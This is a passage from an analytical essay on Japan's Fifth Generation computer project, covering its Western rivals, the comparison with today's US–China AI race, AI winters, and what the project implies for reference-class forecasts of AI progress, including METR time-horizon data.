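Cooper told historians that he had never taken the threat seriously, but his testimony is less solid on this point because the project had already disappointed by then. Garvey warns that many American computer scientists rewrote their past views in this way. Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, seems to have been worried about the Japanese plan, so not everyone there was feigning alarm.

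Donahue, a historian of AI, thinks that Americans also misread what the Japanese wanted. In *The Next Generation Computer*, he writes that American visitors did not see their own goals in ICOT's work and so did not recognize that it had different ones. McCarthy's question about common sense may be an example. But Donahue also describes the project as an effort to overtake the American computer industry, so his account only partly supports Garvey's.

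### Judging the rivals

Garvey also complains that nobody held the four Western programmes to account as strictly as the Japanese one. Taken literally, this is wrong. The universities of Manchester and Sussex evaluated Alvey and found mixed results, according to *To every thing there is a season* (Georghiou 2018), an account by one of the evaluators. Roland says plainly that Strategic Computing never achieved the machine intelligence it promised, though it had some remarkable technical successes.

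Still, the charge of a double standard has some merit. People remember the Japanese project as the standard failure, but Kahn's draft of May 1983 promised a system of 1,000 processors by 1987, logic machines that made 100 million inferences a second by 1990, and speech recognition with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. These targets are close to the Japanese ones, and the first two had earlier deadlines. MCC eventually folded, although one of its AI researchers, Doug Lenat, continued his work in his own company.

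One likely reason is that the American programme changed its goal. DARPA dropped the parts that were not working, kept the strong ones and renamed the effort "high performance computing". This may have been sensible management, but it left critics without a fixed promise to check the results against. Garvey quotes a participant at a 1985 conference who called Strategic Computing a success already because "We've got the money". He treats the remark as typical of how Western countries judged their programmes, but a single joke is weak evidence for that claim.

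Alvey's legacy is hard to judge for a different reason. According to a review published by Maxapress, a book by the programme's former director and a journalist contained no mature assessment of what difference the £350 million had made.

The race also did harm that these budgets don't measure. McCarthy thought the hope of quick applications was drawing too many students away from basic research. In 1984 the software engineer Frederick Brooks, who sat on a Pentagon panel that reviewed Strategic Computing, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready for them.

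### The comparison with China

*"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) treats the Japanese project as the start of an earlier AI arms race between the United States and a rising Asian economy, and draws policy lessons for the rivalry with China. The economist Carl Frey makes a broader comparison in *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance* (2020), which describes a 1988 meeting where American computer scientists looked at the new Japanese computers and concluded that the United States had lost its wide lead. His *How America outcompeted Japan* (2025) adds that American producers had by then left the market for a major type of memory chip.

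Frey's examples make the fear of Japan seem more justified than Garvey's do, because Japanese firms had won a large market. They also show that a rival can win such a market without taking the lead in technology. But they concern chips and computers in general, so they are evidence about national economies more than about the Fifth Generation project. One earlier rival's failure is also weak evidence about how the next rival will do.

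The comparison holds best where people treat an announced plan as evidence of capability. Garvey wrote in 2018 that the Chinese threat, unlike the Japanese one, "may have some substance behind it". His evidence was a government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, through heavy investment and close links between military and civilian research. The plan showed China's intentions, just as JIPDEC's papers had shown Japan's, and Garvey added that only time would tell whether China could deliver.

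Warnings from experts and companies that benefit from alarm need an independent check. A company that warns about China while asking for public money or lighter regulation has the same conflict of interest that Feigenbaum had.

Western observers have much better evidence about China's AI today than they had about Japan's project. When *The Fifth Generation* came out, ICOT had not yet finished its first workstation, so readers had only a ten-year plan to judge. Chinese companies now release working AI models, and outsiders can test many of them alongside American ones. These tests can mislead, for instance if companies hold back their strongest models, but they are a much better guide to the gap than a government's stated ambitions.

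Private money has also changed how the race works. In the early 1980s, American companies showed little enthusiasm for Cooper's programme, so he needed support from Congress, which responded to the threat from Japan. The historian Niall Ferguson now describes two races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. In a working paper, Ferguson (2026) argues that neither is meaningfully regulated and that the only constraints are financial and physical. Competing companies have reason to keep spending even if the foreign threat turns out to be exaggerated, so exposing the exaggeration would slow the race less than it might have in 1983.

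The military stakes differ as well. ICOT was a civilian institute in a country allied with the United States, and the openly military programme of the 1980s was American. Today both governments in the AI race pursue military uses of the technology. The main harm from underestimating Japan would have been lost sales for American firms, though the Pentagon also worried about depending on Japanese chips for its weapons. Underestimating a military rival could do far more harm, so the exaggerated fears of 1983 are a poor reason to dismiss the present ones.

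## What the project can and cannot show in forecasts about AI

Anyone who uses the project in a forecast has to decide what it is an example of, and that choice changes the forecast. Writers have treated it as a research project with a fixed scope and date, as a failed prediction of human-level AI, and as part of an AI winter. It fits some of these categories better than others.

### A project with a scope and a date

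*AI prediction case study 1* (Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2013) examines the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field. The conference's organizers, including John McCarthy, thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where the study appeared, said their estimate was more like an industrial estimate than an ordinary prediction because it gave a scope, an effort and a schedule. The commenter therefore grouped it with ambitious scientific and industrial projects such as the Manhattan Project and the "failed" Fifth Generation project.

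The Japanese project belongs in this class, arguably more than Dartmouth does, because it had a ten-year schedule and a numerical speed target. But two hand-picked examples, one failure and one success, aren't enough to estimate a success rate.

The commenter left out the Moon landing because it only required massive scaling up, while the other projects had to solve unknown problems. By that test, and in line with McCarthy's 1983 review, the Fifth Generation project combined two kinds of work. Building fast logic machines was mostly engineering, but using knowledge intelligently required discoveries. A forecaster can learn from this to separate the parts of an AI plan that engineers already know how to build from the parts that depend on a discovery.

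Armstrong and his coauthors would call the project's proposal a plan, which they define as a prediction that carrying out certain steps will achieve a certain goal. ICOT carried out most of the steps but did not reach the broader goal. That is evidence against the plan, but we can infer little from it about other ways of reaching the same goal.

### A prediction of human-level AI

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, examined the view that people have repeatedly overhyped AI and that today's forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic. For the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, he read histories of the field and traced published forecasts to their original sources. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned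 from the earlier failures. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems that companies could use.

Only three of the 65 forecasts he examined date from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the human brain's. They seem to have had little to do with expert systems.

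This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 70% of the forecasts came from the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists in the 1990s, or a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser warns that searchers with different contacts might have found a fairly different set. The people who did the search could also easily have missed forecasts in Japanese. JIPDEC's hope that machines would approach human intelligence is an obvious candidate for inclusion, but it came with no test, so nobody can score it like a dated prediction, and the project is at most a marginal member of this class.

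### The second AI winter

The term "AI winter" came from inside the field. Muehlhauser describes a 1984 panel at which the moderator, Drew McDermott, spoke of "deep unease" among researchers who had worked in AI for more than a few years. They worried that expectations were too high and that this would end in disaster. McDermott wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public to prevent an "AI Winter".

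Sources disagree about when the AI winter happened. Brooks (1988), in *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, wrote that expert systems had recently gone from boom to bust. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, dates the winter from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, while *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) places its start in the United States in the 1990s.

| Date | AI business and funding, mainly American | Fifth Generation project |
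|---|---|---|
| 1984 | panel warns of an "AI Winter" | initial stage |
| 1985 | about $1 billion a year goes into expert systems | intermediate stage begins |
| March 1988 | Brooks writes that the bust has begun | intermediate stage continues |
| 1989 to 1991 | winter, by Senator's dates | MITI's spending is at its highest |
| June 1992 | winter continues | closing conference and evaluations |
| March 1995 | winter is ending, by Senator's dates | follow-on project finishes |

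The project's end cannot have started the AI winter, because the bust was under way more than four years before the 1992 evaluations. Senator attributes the winter partly to the weaknesses of expert systems, which became unreliable at the edges of their knowledge, could not learn, and were expensive to build and maintain. Senator also notes that the specialized Lisp machines that ran many of them lost to general-purpose workstations, whose makers had many more customers. According to *NLP Meets the World* (2025), the computer scientist James Hendler partly blamed American funding cuts in the 1970s. He also argued that AI researchers had disowned expert systems even though these were succeeding in industry.

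Disappointment with ICOT may have made the AI winter worse. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* connects the two, describing how optimism about the project gave way to skepticism by the end of the 1980s. Such an effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

The case that the project fed the AI boom is stronger. Fear of it helped win public money for AI in the United States, and probably in Britain. But companies also had their own reasons to invest. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, one expert system was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The project ended during the AI winter that followed the boom. MITI's annual spending on it had peaked just as confidence elsewhere was falling, so its funding did not follow the American cycle.

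### How the count changes the forecast

Laplace's rule of succession turns a reference class into a probability. It estimates the chance that the next case will succeed as:

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the rule gives 1/2 when there are no cases. It assumes that the cases are independent and have the same chance of success.

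Suppose someone estimates the chance that the next large AI programme will succeed from the Fifth Generation project and its four Western rivals, namely MCC, Strategic Computing, Alvey and ESPRIT. The counts below are assumptions chosen to show how sensitive the estimate is, and the last row uses the LessWrong commenter's two examples instead.

| Way of counting | Successes | Cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
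| All five programmes, each a failure | 0 | 5 | 1/7, about 14% |
| One failure, because four were partly reactions to the first | 0 | 1 | 1/3, about 33% |
| The Japanese project alone, a success on its speed target | 1 | 1 | 2/3, about 67% |
| The Japanese project as a failure, the Manhattan Project as a success | 1 | 2 | 1/2, or 50% |

The first row is the hardest to defend. It includes MCC, which companies paid for, and doesn't account for the mixed results that evaluators found for Alvey. It also treats the programmes as independent, although all five drew on the computing and AI techniques of the early 1980s. A weakness in those techniques would have hurt all five programmes.

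The table also shows how little a forecaster can learn from one case. By itself, the Japanese project moves the estimate from 1/2 to either 1/3 or 2/3, depending on how it is scored. It has much less effect in a larger class: if ten of twenty other projects had succeeded, adding the Japanese one as a failure would lower the estimate from 50% to about 48%.

A more serious problem is that forecasters rarely know the whole class. They use the cases they remember, which in AI probably include too many failures. Suppose ten of twenty programmes succeeded, but a forecaster remembers eight of the failures and only three of the successes. The rule then gives 4/13, or about 31%, instead of 50%.

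People often stop calling a technique AI once it works, which is one reason to expect this bias. Senator describes how the rule-based processing of expert systems became a feature of ordinary database software. Brooks recalls explaining an AI method to a group from industry, whose technical lead objected that it wasn't intelligence, just a program that solved the problem.

Bold predictions are also easier to remember than cautious ones. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser contrasts such quotations with a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

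### Two recent warnings

In *We Have Been Here Before*, Silva uses the project to warn about the present AI boom. He sees the same pattern in fusion energy and virtual reality. A technology works under controlled conditions, and brilliant advocates predict that it will transform the world, underestimating how far it is from doing so. Other technologies then solve the actual problems, and the original one survives as useful infrastructure. By his account, Japan set out to build thinking machines within a decade, and the project ended "having produced none of its central goals".

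That verdict is fair if the central goal was human-like thought, but wrong if the goals include the speed target. Silva's explanation also weakens his comparison, because he blames the failures of the 1980s on the assumption that intelligence consists of rules and logic, and today's leading systems don't rely on that assumption. His point about the gap between a demonstration and general ability still applies, because people can mistake one for the other with any method.

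InterFM's *8月20日（木）放送のテーマ：「生成AIの日本の歴史」* (2026) covers an August 2026 radio broadcast on the history of generative AI in Japan. The presenter, Dr. Tomabechi, says he took part in the Fifth Generation project from Carnegie Mellon University and often visited ICOT. He draws the lesson that engineers should start with the mathematics and algorithms, and only then design hardware to run them. In Japan, he says, it is easier to get money for objects people can see, so the hardware becomes the goal. He sees the same tendency in quantum computing today.

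His warning fits the history of ICOT's special processors, but his numbers are less reliable. He puts the budget at 10 to 15 billion yen a year, while MITI's spending averaged roughly 5 billion. He also mainly criticizes how Japan funds technology, which gives little reason to doubt AI in general.

### The same goal by another method

The strongest reply to the pessimists is that AI now does much of what the planners wanted. Tokyo Weekender compares the project's vision of talking to a computer in plain language to using ChatGPT. Current systems also translate and reason through problems. They learned these skills from enormous amounts of text and from practice on problems with checkable answers, whereas ICOT's programmers wrote out the logic by hand. The project's failure is therefore much stronger evidence against its method and timetable than against the possibility of achieving its goal.

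This also means that a judgment about an old prediction can become outdated. In 2013, Armstrong and his coauthors wrote that nobody had yet completed the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal, which included getting machines to use language and form abstractions. That was reasonable then but is out of date now.

Brooks's 1988 column shows how the outside view can be right about timing and still mislead. After describing the expert-system bust, he identified neural networks as the next fashion and warned that they had already disappointed people in the 1960s. Investors who listened to him would have avoided many years of waiting. But today's language models are neural networks, so anyone who wrote off the method for good would have been wrong. Brooks did not go that far, since he expected faster computers to make neural networks more widely useful.

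In a 2025 commentary on the column, Brooks returned to a Stanford professor's 1962 hope that people would teach a machine in human language. The professor's hardware had 102 adjustable weights, the numbers a neural network changes as it learns, and he planned to expand it to 1,500. Brooks calls the prediction "directionally right" but unwarranted when it was made, because fulfilling it required decades of research and more than a billion times as many weights. The same judgment applies to the broader hopes for the Fifth Generation project.

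Evidence of AI progress is much better now than it was in 1982. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's tasks, which are largely in software, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A high time horizon is better evidence of practical ability than a high LIPS score because it is based on finished tasks rather than steps of reasoning.

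The exact lengths of the time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

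Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long tasks take humans with how hard they are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive, but most of the growth since March 2025 has been above that easier range.

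Recent forecasts have also been too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one example. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecasts for software "much too conservative". METR's November figure comes from a different set of tasks, so it does not establish how far off she was. A fair record of AI forecasts should still include her case along with the famous promises that failed.

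### What a skeptic can still argue

Skeptics can point out that METR's strongest results come from tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is similarly hard to check, so AI that speeds up programming might still leave the slowest part of research to people. This is a good reason to distrust fixed schedules, particularly for goals that depend on discoveries.

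Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A gap this large between benchmarks and everyday work is compatible with rapid progress, but it should make forecasters wary of turning a benchmark trend directly into a date.

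The doubt about specialized hardware has weakened. Senator notes that manufacturers made AI hardware in small quantities in the 1980s, mainly for research labs, while today's AI chips come from some of the world's richest companies and are part of the wider computing infrastructure. The remaining risk is that chips suited to today's models could lose much of their value if a different kind of AI replaced those models.

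Skeptics' strongest argument is about economic payoff. Digital Equipment's savings did not prevent the bust, so a technology can be useful and still disappoint investors. Senator adds that expert systems often did only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed illness well didn't save doctors much time, because diagnosis is a small part of what they do. Current AI could also save little time wherever people still have to do most of the work around it.

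The sums at risk are also far larger. Senator compares the roughly $1 billion of 1985 with more than $252 billion of corporate AI investment in 2024, and cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. He thinks a slow deflation is the most likely outcome, though he doesn't rule out that AI will justify the boom. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), which models booms and busts in technology, warns that demand could collapse if progress stalls, or through disillusionment or a regulatory shock even if the technology keeps improving.
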